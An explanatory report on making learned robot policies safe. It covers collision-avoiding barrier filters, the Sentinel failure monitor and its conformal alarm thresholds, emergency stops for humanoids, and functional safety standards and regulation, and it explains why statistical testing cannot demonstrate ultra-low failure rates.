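Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a filter around the VLA π0.5. Their program continually computes a barrier function from camera data. The function is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The filter covers the whole arm and any object it has grasped, and π0.5 needs no retraining. On SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with obstacles, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter than without it. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the system on a physical arm, with moving obstacles and people interfering.

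The theory of barrier functions rules out collisions under its assumptions, but the measured rate of avoidance was 91.2%, so the robot failed to avoid a collision in about one run in eleven. In those runs, the cameras may have missed part of an obstacle, the arm may not have followed its commands exactly, or no safe command may have been left. The increase from 23.1% is still very large, and a developer would have good reason to use such a filter, though not to regard it as a guarantee.

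A collision filter also does not check whether the task itself is sensible. The essay *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* distinguishes action safety, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from decision safety, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. The arm could put the toy there slowly and gently without exceeding any limit on distance or force. Some researchers have written filters that enforce rules about particular objects, but someone has to think of each rule, and the robot has to recognise both the toy and the stove.

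### Sentinel, a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor checks a policy while it runs and warns or intervenes when failure looks likely. It can cover failures that nobody has defined in terms of distance or force. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents a monitor called Sentinel that needs no examples of failure. Sentinel combines a detector for erratic movements with one for robots that move smoothly but make no progress.

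The first detector, STAC, uses the fact that many policies predict further ahead than they act. In most of Agia's experiments, the policy predicts 16 movements, carries out the first four, and then predicts 16 more. The last 12 movements of the old prediction cover the same period as the first 12 of the new one. If the policy is working properly, these overlapping parts should largely agree.

Comparing one old prediction with one new one would cause many false alarms, because these policies choose partly at random. A policy that could pass an obstacle on either side might plan to go left in one sample and right in the next. STAC therefore draws up to 256 predictions at each point and measures how much the old and new sets differ. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which allows it to catch a slight but persistent jitter that no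 single comparison would reveal.

The second detector is a vision-language model. It receives video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It writes questions about what the robot and the objects have done, answers them, and classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". The model needs video because a single image doesn't show what has changed. When GPT-4o was given only the latest image of robots closing a box, it classified every successful run as a failure. With video, it classified 91% of them as "ok".

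### How well Sentinel detects failures

Agia tested the monitors on policies facing conditions that their demonstrations did not cover. In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box with three lids, and the box changed size. In another, they had to cover an object with a cloth, and the object changed position. A physical robot had to push a chair under a table from new starting positions. In the results table, a false alarm is an alarm during a run that succeeded.

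| Test | STAC: failures detected | STAC: false alarms | Sentinel: failures detected | Sentinel: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures (simulated) | 99% | 6% | 100% | 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly stalled progress (simulated) | 65% | 3% | 96% | 14% |
| Covering an object (simulated) | 12% | 7% | 88% | 11% |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | 80% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

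STAC missed most failures in the cloth task because the policy's predictions were consistent even when it released the cloth before reaching the object. The vision-language model caught most of these failures but also raised some extra false alarms.

Agia also compared STAC with three detectors that measure how unfamiliar the camera's view is. With boxes of a new size, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three detectors raised an alarm in every successful run. They had correctly detected distribution shift, but the shift had not made the policy fail. STAC raised a false alarm in only 7% of those successful runs.

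The physical test was small. Sentinel detected all ten failures, but at 95% confidence its miss rate on similar failures could still be as high as 26%. It raised one false alarm in ten successful runs, so its false alarm rate could be as high as 39%. The experiments first appeared in 2024 and used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current vision-language model would probably judge the videos better.

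Speed is a more serious limitation for safety. On the physical robot, Sentinel raised its alarm an average of 9.6 seconds into a failed run. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer a query, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 7 metres. Agia uses the model only for failures that don't need urgent intervention, and states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict them. Agia also ran the detectors on recordings of completed runs, so the results measure how often an alarm would have sounded, not how much damage it would have prevented.

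The value of an alarm also depends on how often the policy fails. A monitor might detect 95% of failures and raise a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. If the policy fails in half of 1,000 runs, the monitor produces 475 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If a better policy fails in only ten of them, the monitor produces nine or ten correct alarms and 99 false ones. A monitor that was useful in the laboratory can become a nuisance on a robot that rarely fails, and people may then disable it or delay its response, as Uber delayed its system's braking.

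### Setting the alarm threshold with conformal prediction

A low threshold for STAC would interrupt many good runs, and a high one would miss failures. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the threshold so that false alarms stay below a stated rate. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

Suppose developers record 99 successful runs, calculate the final STAC score of each, and use the 95th-lowest score as the threshold. The robot then completes another successful run in the same conditions. The new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It can exceed the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

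For M calibration runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate δ, the position of the threshold is

(M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number

With M = 99 and δ = 5%, this gives 100 × 0.95 = 95. The guarantee covers the entire run because STAC sums differences that cannot be negative. The total never falls, so if it crosses the threshold at any point, the final score is also above the threshold.

The method needs at least 19 runs for a 5% guarantee. The simulated tests used 50, but Agia calibrated the chair test on only ten successful runs. With ten runs, the formula puts the threshold at the 11th score, which doesn't exist, and even a threshold at the highest of the ten scores guarantees only a rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

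The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs that developers might have collected. With any one set of 99 runs, the actual rate would usually be between 2% and 10%. More calibration runs narrow this range.

The most important assumption is that future runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Otherwise the new score is no longer equally likely to take each of the 100 places. If glare in a new kitchen makes the policy's predictions less steady, 30% of successful runs there might exceed the old threshold. This would not contradict the theorem, which does not apply to that kitchen. Agia found this problem when calibrating STAC on the policy's training demonstrations instead of its own successful runs. False alarms rose significantly, which Agia attributes to the policy's small errors compounding and taking it into situations that the demonstrations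 did not cover.

The theorem limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia points out that a guarantee of detection would also require data from failed runs, and would apply to failures like those in the data. The proof covers only STAC. The vision-language model has no such guarantee, and since either detector can trigger Sentinel's alarm, their false-alarm rates can add up. Sentinel's detection rates and its false-alarm rates under changed conditions are therefore experimental measurements.

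### When stopping is the wrong response

An alarm is useful only if the robot can do something safer than continue. A robot folding towels can just stop, but one supporting a patient's weight cannot. An arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep the hand trapped, and cutting the power can make a legged robot fall. Pausing can also hurt performance on ordinary tasks, as it did for one policy in LIBERO-Pro2.0.

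Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot always has to choose some action, even when its monitor reports that a learned component is unreliable. For example, a delivery drone whose object detector has failed could land as a fallback, but with limited sensing it might land on a busy road. The fallback may therefore need a separate source of information, so that a drone that can't trust its camera doesn't use that camera to choose a landing place.

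For a household robot carrying a pan of hot water, a reasonable fallback might be to slow down, keep the pan level and set it on the nearest clear surface. This is difficult, and the robot needs to perceive the surface correctly. Simplex works best where the backup is much simpler than the main task, as with a cart that only has to brake. When the safe action requires nearly as much skill as the main task, there may be no simple controller to verify.

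The false-alarm rate also affects the choice of fallback. In the example of a policy that fails in ten of 1,000 runs, only about 9% of alarms are correct. If stopping always prevents the failure but does some harm of its own, it is worthwhile only when a failure would be more than 11 times as harmful as a stop. Stopping is easily justified if the robot may be about to hit someone, but it may not be if the robot is blocking an emergency corridor and the likely failure is a late meal. A sensible design gives different alarms different responses, such as slowing down, asking a person for help or putting down the load.

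Sellers of safety filters argue that gradual correction avoids much of this problem. In Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025), Andrew Singletary, chief executive of the safety-software company 3Laws, writes that abrupt stops can damage equipment and delay production, whereas a barrier function redirects the robot and lets it keep working. His example is an experimental US Air Force jet on which 3Laws software enforced limits on position, altitude and acceleration. A filter does interrupt the robot less, but a toddler under a duvet is much harder to represent than those limits, which are easy to express as numbers and can be measured by an aircraft's instruments.

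### Judging the whole robot over time

Some unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous than others. Sinha and colleagues note that a drone is less likely to crash if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed than if it fails to detect a nearby tree. A useful monitor estimates whether an error will affect what the robot does, instead of treating all unfamiliar images alike. A household robot could refuse to pick up an object it doesn't recognise, or compare the policy's grip with one calculated by an older, non-learned method.

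Persistent errors are more dangerous than scattered ones. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person ten times in a row would be one in ten billion. But darkness affects every image on a night run, so the detector may miss the person in all of them. Averages from shuffled test images do not reveal this, and a safeguard that relies on at least one detection in ten images may fail on such a run.

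A robot can also reduce the shift it faces. It can move slowly where it has little data, which makes errors less consequential and gives the monitor more time. Afterwards, developers can retrain the policy on what it encountered. Sinha and colleagues warn against saving data only after accidents, because a reliable robot has very few accidents while its learned components may still make many errors. Monitors can help by marking the runs worth examining, even if an alarm came too late to change the outcome.

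### Keeping a fleet running

Robots also fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, runs robots in warehouses and factories as a service. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, by two Agility engineers (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), describes a robot as a computer that can move and is on unreliable Wi-Fi. Movement makes the connection less stable, and a fault in the cloud software that assigns work can affect many robots at once.

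They therefore design for lost connections. Robots store data until they can send it, and the cloud software later reconciles its records with what happened. A command that arrives twice must have the same effect as one that arrives once. "Go to shelf 4" meets this requirement, while a repeated "move forward one metre" would send the robot a metre too far. Bogle and Corpuz also recommend an explicit "unknown" state for robots that lose their connection. If the screen still shows a robot's last status, "idle", a worker could be misled into thinking the robot is standing still.

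They rank quick repair above preventing every failure. The reason is clear from the usual formula for availability, the share of time that a machine is ready for work:

Availability = average time between failures ÷ (average time between failures + average repair time)

A hypothetical robot that fails every ten hours and takes 30 minutes to repair is available 95.2% of the time. Doubling the time between failures raises this to 97.6%, but cutting the repair time to five minutes raises it to 99.2%. Repair time includes the time taken to detect the failure, so a monitor like Sentinel could improve availability without improving the policy. Bogle and Corpuz's account is evidence of how Agility works, but it doesn't show how reliable the company's robots are because it gives no availability figures for Agility's own fleet.

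This ranking suits dropped boxes and lost connections but not injuries, which a quick repair cannot undo, and Agility treats protecting people as a separate problem. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the hardware, Agility is building a dedicated system for detecting humans. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that the company had a first prototype of a robot able to work close to people and was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027.

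## Safety standards and the emergency stop of a legged robot

An emergency stop usually cuts the power. On a fixed robot arm, brakes then lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) traces the history of robot safety in factories from an accident at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979. The usual safeguard became a fence that cut the robot's power when someone opened it, and people died when someone had bypassed it.

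In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a humanoid that loses power can fall over and crush someone. Some models weigh about 80 kg. If such a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 700 joules (80 × 9.8 × 0.9), as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 7 metres.

In August 2026, a humanoid fell during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. Videos show it on its back, thrashing its arms and legs while several engineers try to restrain it. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that its remote-control connection had apparently failed. Mala Bhargava writes in a Mint column that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off. The videos are good evidence of the fall and the struggle, but the cause is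 less certain because neither account cites the manufacturer or an investigation.

The safe action for a legged robot depends on its posture. Once the robot in Beijing was on its back, cutting the power would have been the right response, since it could not fall any further. Bhargava wants every home robot to have a hardware switch that cuts power to its movement without relying on Wi-Fi or the robot's own software. Such a switch would have helped in Beijing, but it would make a standing robot fall.

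A better design is a controlled stop, in which the robot kneels or sits before the power goes off. A separate timer can cut the power after a few seconds if the software has not finished the movement. A controlled stop does not help if the battery fails or a knee joint breaks, because the robot may then be unable to lower itself.

A controlled stop also needs space. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s. A fixed arm with a reach of 0.9 metres that stops in 0.3 seconds has to detect the person about 1.4 metres away. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall that takes two seconds to sit down, and might topple while doing so, has to detect the person about 4.9 metres away, which is more than the length of many living rooms.

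### How engineers set a target for a safety function

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. A safety function is one protective action against one hazard, such as stopping an arm when a person comes too close. *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged reproduction of an ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, gives the usual order of priority for reducing risk. Designers first try to remove the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn the user about the remaining risks. For a humanoid, that might mean making it lighter, adding a system that stops it near people, and telling the owner to keep toddlers away.

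IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how this works under ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related controls of machines. Designers list the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including cleaning and repair, and they consider foreseeable misuse, such as people defeating the safeguards. They estimate each risk as if the machine had no protection yet. If a control system has to reduce the risk, three questions determine how dependable it must be:

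- Could the injury be serious or fatal?
- Are people exposed to the hazard often or for long periods?
- Can they avoid the harm once the danger appears?

The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e, with e the strictest. A fall by a heavy humanoid could cause a serious injury. If people are often nearby and can hardly get out of the way, the risk graph reproduced by Certifico gives level e. For the same hazard in a warehouse aisle that people seldom enter, it gives level d.

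Each level sets a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that prevent the safety function from working. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table combines Certifico's figures with those in Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). The last column applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as a home smoke alarm.

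| IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 level with the same hourly range | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | b and c | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | None | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

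Level d allows a safety function to fail dangerously between once in a million hours and once in 10 million hours. One machine running day and night would take 114 years to reach a million hours, but a fleet of ten thousand robots working eight hours a day runs for 29 million hours a year. A level d function could therefore fail dangerously between about 3 and 29 times a year across the fleet. A failure injures someone only if a person needs the protection before anyone notices and repairs the fault.

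By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one per million hours by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure. Engineers calculate the rate instead. According to IFA, they combine the failure records of the components with the structure of the circuit, the share of faults that its self-tests detect, and protection against a single cause disabling two channels at once. Safety systems with two channels have to include countermeasures against such causes, for example dirt, overheating or a short circuit.

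### When nothing has broken

A performance level gives little information about how often a system that works as built will misread what is in front of it. Suppose a robot's person detector has level d electronics that fail dangerously once in a million hours, but its neural network misses one person in 1,000, perhaps because they are lying on the floor or partly behind a sofa. In a home with 50 encounters a day, the robot would miss somebody about every 20 days, or once in 480 hours. That is roughly 2,000 times as often as the electronics fail.

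ISO 13849 covers design errors as well as worn parts. IFA notes that software faults account for a large proportion of these errors, and that the standard requires stricter measures against them at higher levels. But engineers can recognise a software fault only if they know what the software should have done. They can specify this completely for a gate switch, but not for software that detects people in camera images, because nobody can list every image that contains a person. IFA also points out that a safety function reduces risk only if the designers defined it correctly. If a level e circuit stops a robot when the camera system detects a person, it doesn't protect anyone the system fails to detect.

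Redundancy helps less with neural networks than with processors from separate suppliers, which may fail independently. Two networks trained on similar images can both miss the same crouching child. Distribution shift then acts as a common cause of failure, like dirt or overheating in an electrical system, and it can't be detected from the failure rates of the individual components.

A robot can avoid having to recognise people by slowing down for any nearby object. Mantis Robotics makes a fixed arm that measures the distance to objects around it and adjusts its speed, which can reach 10 m/s without a fence. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the arm had been certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, with all its safety functions at level d. The company presents the arm as a foundation for safe humanoids, but the certificate covers a fixed arm with a reach of 90 cm. A legged humanoid would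 also need a safe way to respond after sensing a person, because it cannot simply stop.

### AI inside a safety function

TR 5469 states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. The report therefore proposes a way to sort AI components by how well engineers can justify relying on them:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are sufficient, as they may be for a simple linear formula whose numbers an engineer can check.
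- **Class II:** existing standards are not sufficient, but additional tests and design methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods achieves it.

Deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, according to the report, although the ordinary code that runs them can belong to Class I.

The report also grades the AI's role. At usage level A1, the AI can make automatic decisions within a safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by making the system intervene more often. At level D, the AI is separated from the safety function and cannot affect it, and developers can apply existing standards whatever the AI's class. Independent safety filters are meant to provide this separation.

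Keeping the safety function separate from learned components is difficult in a legged robot. A wheeled robot can use a learned policy to fold towels and a simple circuit to stop its wheels. A humanoid must keep its balance while it stops, and in some robots, such as Figure's, a learned model also controls the walking. If a robot relied on a learned controller to kneel safely when someone pressed the stop button, that controller would be part of the safety function, at level A1. A verified backup, as in Simplex, might have to take over while the robot was standing on one foot and holding a laundry basket.

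TR 5469's example scheme also allows only AI at level D to keep learning after development, because a system that changes moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The report gives guidance, so a product cannot be certified against it. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series. Comments on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to an ISO/IEC project listing.

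### Which standards apply to which robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides robots mainly by where they work. The table shows the main robot standards, including drafts as ISO listed them in June 2026.

| Standard | Robots covered | Home use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots | Excluded | Published February 2025 |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Included | Current, under revision |
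| ISO/FDIS 13482 | Service robots for personal or commercial use | Included | Final draft awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Excluded | Committee draft |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was the first major revision since 2011. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* explains that it makes explicit the functional safety requirements that were previously implied. The contents list of ISO (2025) includes emergency stops, limits on stopping time and distance, and monitoring of the distance between robot and person. But the scope published by ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, service robots, and medical and healthcare robots, so the standard does not cover a home humanoid or a hospital cart.

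ISO 13482 is the safety standard that most closely fits a household robot. The 2014 edition covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. When it was published, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions (ISO, 2014). Without such limits, a designer can measure how hard an arm hits someone but has no agreed maximum to compare it with. A revision that covers service robots more broadly reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, but ISO still listed it as awaiting approval eleven months later.

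Neither standard was written for robots that fall when they lose power. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume the robot is fixed in place or stable at rest. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, no ISO standard covered balancing robots in industry, although companies were already using them.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It defines a robot with "actively controlled stability" as one that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes two-legged and four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that ISO approved the project in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part,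 and publication is planned for around May 2028. She called this a fast schedule for a standard.

Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. ISO explicitly excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The standard would therefore not have covered the robot in Beijing, which fell in a public exhibition hall and may have been under remote control. A company could still use the standard's methods for a home robot, but a certificate for warehouse use would be poor evidence that a robot is safe around children.

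### The law in Europe and the United States

ISO standards are voluntary, but laws and customers can give them force. In the European Union, a machine that follows a recognised product standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal safety requirements. IFA describes this arrangement under the older Machinery Directive.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces that directive and, as corrected in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires independent assessment, rather than certification by the manufacturer, for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and for machines with such systems built in. Autonomous machines must also stay within their defined task and space, and software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions.

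A policy that only folds towels would not trigger the independent assessment, but a learned person detector that stops the robot might. That depends largely on the meaning of "self-evolving", which clearly fits a detector that keeps learning in the customer's home but less obviously fits one that stopped learning before the sale. Both can fail under distribution shift, so a reading that covers only the first would leave out many systems that can fail this way.

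The United States has no comparable rule for home humanoids. A product liability lawyer writing on the legal site Mondaq concludes that no coherent federal or state framework governs them, because existing rules were written for robot vacuum cleaners and factory arms. General law still requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards. An injured customer can also sue over a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings, though only after the injury, whereas certification has to happen before the sale.

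The lawyer expects design claims to be particularly difficult because a robot's neural network may keep changing after purchase, leaving a court unsure which design to judge. But some robots use a fixed model, like those in Figure's 30-home test, which a court could examine as it was on the day of an accident if the company had kept a copy. Inadequate warnings may be easier to prove, for example if a company never told buyers when its robot might topple or grip too hard.

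### Products ahead of the rules

Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that makers including Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics expect humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months. Counted from October 2026, that period ends in April 2028, a month before ISO 25785-1 is due. Humanoids for home use are already on sale, and ISO 25785-1 will not cover them.

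China is expanding production and writing standards at the same time. A draft government guideline proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including standards for safety and for testing what the robots can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026, and a separate government programme aims for the capacity to deploy robots by the ten thousand.

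*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity. It also found that key standards lagged behind the technology.

Manufacturers told Mint that they know of no one a humanoid has seriously hurt or killed. Without a count of the hours that humanoids have spent near people, this is weak evidence about the injury rate. Many have worked behind barriers, such as the Plexiglas cage around Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory. Mint also describes a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the H2-X, which Unitree intends for security and emergency rescue, lost part of a leg in a failed flip in October 2026, one day after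 its launch. A failed stunt is not much evidence about ordinary walking, but it shows that a fall can also break the robot and leave it unable to carry out a controlled stop.

Manufacturers deal with falling in very different ways. Neura Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, and collapses onto itself if it can't. This would make the danger zone much smaller than if the robot toppled at full length. However, the collapse requires the remaining joints to work, and Neura's founder gave Mint no figures for how often it succeeds.

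Dexmate's robots have long arms and a wheeled base instead of legs. The base holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. This kind of solution is preferred in functional safety because it removes most of the hazard instead of guarding against it. However, a wheeled robot cannot easily climb stairs. Cobot, which makes wheeled robots for hospitals and factories, also limits them to walking speed and a modest grip, so that any collision involves little energy.

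Companies that keep the legs can greatly reduce the energy of a fall by making the robot lighter. A fall from the same height by 1X's soft-bodied, 30 kg NEO would release about 265 joules instead of 700. A fall onto a baby could still be fatal. A lighter robot can also lift less, which limits how much weight designers can remove from a machine meant to carry laundry or help someone out of a chair.

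## The argument for engineering guarantees, and the objections to it

An engineering guarantee is a bound on dangerous behaviour that follows from a machine's design under stated assumptions, not from test scores alone. For instance, if a robot arm's motors are too weak to break a bone, engineers can rule out that injury without measuring how often it happens. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* makes the main case for building learned systems around such bounds. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, released the report on 22 October 2025. It describes the field as it stood at the end of 2024, before π0.5 and Helix 2.5 had done chores in unfamiliar homes.

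The committee cites the commercial jet as one of its models of success. According to figures cited by the National Academies, the risk of a fatal accident in 2022 was so low that a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years before being in one. Engineers reached this level by listing the ways a machine could cause harm, limiting how often each part may fail, and checking each part against a written specification, whereas a learned component's only specification is its training examples.

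Applied to robots near people, the argument has six steps:

1. Nobody can sample every home or hospital in which a robot will work.
2. Nobody can trust a learned component on inputs outside its training data.
3. A robot's errors can injure people.
4. A robot acts so often that a small error rate produces regular failures.
5. No feasible amount of testing can prove that dangerous failures are rare enough.
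6. Some of the assurance must therefore come from the design.

### Unsampled homes and unfamiliar inputs

A company can't test a robot in every home, but a random sample of a few hundred would give a fair estimate of how often the robot fails on average. That sample would probably miss rare hazards, though. Suppose one home in 10,000 has a feature that makes the robot dangerous, such as a glass door its sensors cannot detect. A sample of 300 homes has only a 3% chance of including such a home, but a company that sold a million robots would put about 100 of them in homes like that.

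The committee's claim about unfamiliar inputs is harder to assess because it is hard to define which inputs the training data cover. Camera images have so many pixels that a pixel-by-pixel comparison puts every image far from every other. The committee adds that it is difficult to determine with existing methods whether the training data cover a new input well.

Advocates of learning can fairly reply that broader training data keep reducing the range of conditions that the data don't cover. Varied training data made CLIP more robust than earlier classifiers and π0.5 almost as good in unfamiliar homes as in familiar ones. Videos of people greatly improved Helix 2.5's success at whole chores. These results refute the claim that learned systems "cannot be trusted" if it means that they will fail on anything new.

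A weaker version of the claim still holds. Nobody can tell in advance which new inputs such a system will handle, and better average performance does not help the household with the glass door. Broad training also makes one part of the problem worse, because the committee notes that models trained on very broad data have a wider scope than any earlier system but that engineers find it harder to describe the conditions in which these models work. Methods for proving properties of neural networks lag far behind the models. Researchers benchmark these methods on small image collections, and the National Academies consider it infeasible to scale them up enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for the largest models. The most robust systems are therefore among the least likely to be proved safe directly.

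### Ten thousand movements a day

In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) illustrate how small error rates add up. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, they write, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. Those mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

Most of those mistakes would be harmless, such as a missed grip or a cup set down in the wrong place. If one mistake in 1,000 injured someone, the robot would cause an injury every ten days. To reduce this to one injury in ten years, its makers would have to lower the risk by a factor of 365.

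They could do so by raising the share of movements the policy gets right from 99% to about 99.997%. Or they could leave the policy alone and change the robot, using padding, weaker motors and a filter that slows the arm near people, so that only one mistake in 365,000 injures someone. They could also do some of both, since making mistakes 20 times rarer and each one 20 times less likely to injure someone would cut the risk by a factor of 400. An advantage of changing the robot is that nobody needs to know how the policy will behave in an unfamiliar kitchen.

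The share of mistakes that cause injury is an invented number, and it would differ greatly between a robot that folds towels and one that pours tea. The example also doesn't define what counts as one of the 10,000 movements. It shows that a percentage that sounds high can be poor when a robot acts all day, but not how dangerous any particular robot is.

### Errors per image and failures per hour

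The committee illustrates the gap between machine learning and safety engineering with a comparison that needs correcting. It writes that a 5% error rate on ImageNet counts as excellent, whereas critical subsystems must have failure rates below one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The report's summary makes the same comparison with an accuracy of 97%, taken from a 2019 paper. The committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

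The 5% is a share of images, while the one in a billion is aviation's limit on failures per hour for some equipment. Because the units differ, their ratio, 50 million, doesn't measure how much safer a robot has to become.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, give a formula for converting between the two. If a program receives K inputs an hour and gets each one wrong with probability p, then

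Chance of at least one failure in t hours = 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A classifier with a 5% error rate that processes ten camera images a second gets about 1,800 of the 36,000 images wrong each hour. To keep the chance of failure over a ten-hour flight to one in a billion, a program that processes ten inputs a second can have an error probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Per input, the gap between the two error rates is far wider than the committee's comparison suggests.

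But the formula counts every wrong output as a failure of the whole system, which is much too strict for camera images. Many errors on ImageNet confuse one breed of dog with another, and a robot that has to avoid the dog can ignore the difference. A robot also takes many images of a person as it approaches, and another sensor may stop it even if the camera system misses the person in all of them. A fairer estimate is

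Dangerous failures per hour = encounters with people per hour × chance of missing the person throughout × chance that nothing else prevents harm

If a robot meets people 50 times a day and misses one in 1,000, its misses are about 2,000 times as frequent as the failures allowed for the weakest safety function at performance level d. The robot's other safeguards could let through only about one miss in 2,000 to match level d, or one in 2 million to match aviation's one in a billion.

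This correction invalidates the committee's arithmetic but not its conclusion. Even with a detector that finds 99.9% of people, safety depends heavily on the rest of the machine. A safety engineer also cannot convert an ImageNet score into the rate they need, because the score does not measure how often a detector misses the same person for several seconds in a row.

The National Academies propose two remedies. One is to design systems that reach the required rate even though their learned components cannot, for example by adding radar or laser sensors that work when the camera fails. The other is to redesign the learned components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain. Given the state of verification, the second remedy is much further off.

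### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a test of a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

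Developers who fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement may still need an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

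Systems that make few decisions and that developers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test lasts only about 16 months. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use for flight control, but it could be useful for some of a robot's decisions. A care robot might choose which medicine to fetch only a few times a day, and its makers could simulate that choice millions of times. Its hand movements would be harder to test this way because they occur many times a second and depend on friction and contact, which are hard to simulate.

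Littlewood and Strigini also examined the limits of testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that their basic message was still valid, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the main uncertainty after a billion hours without a failure is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the software's outputs can recognise a wrong one.

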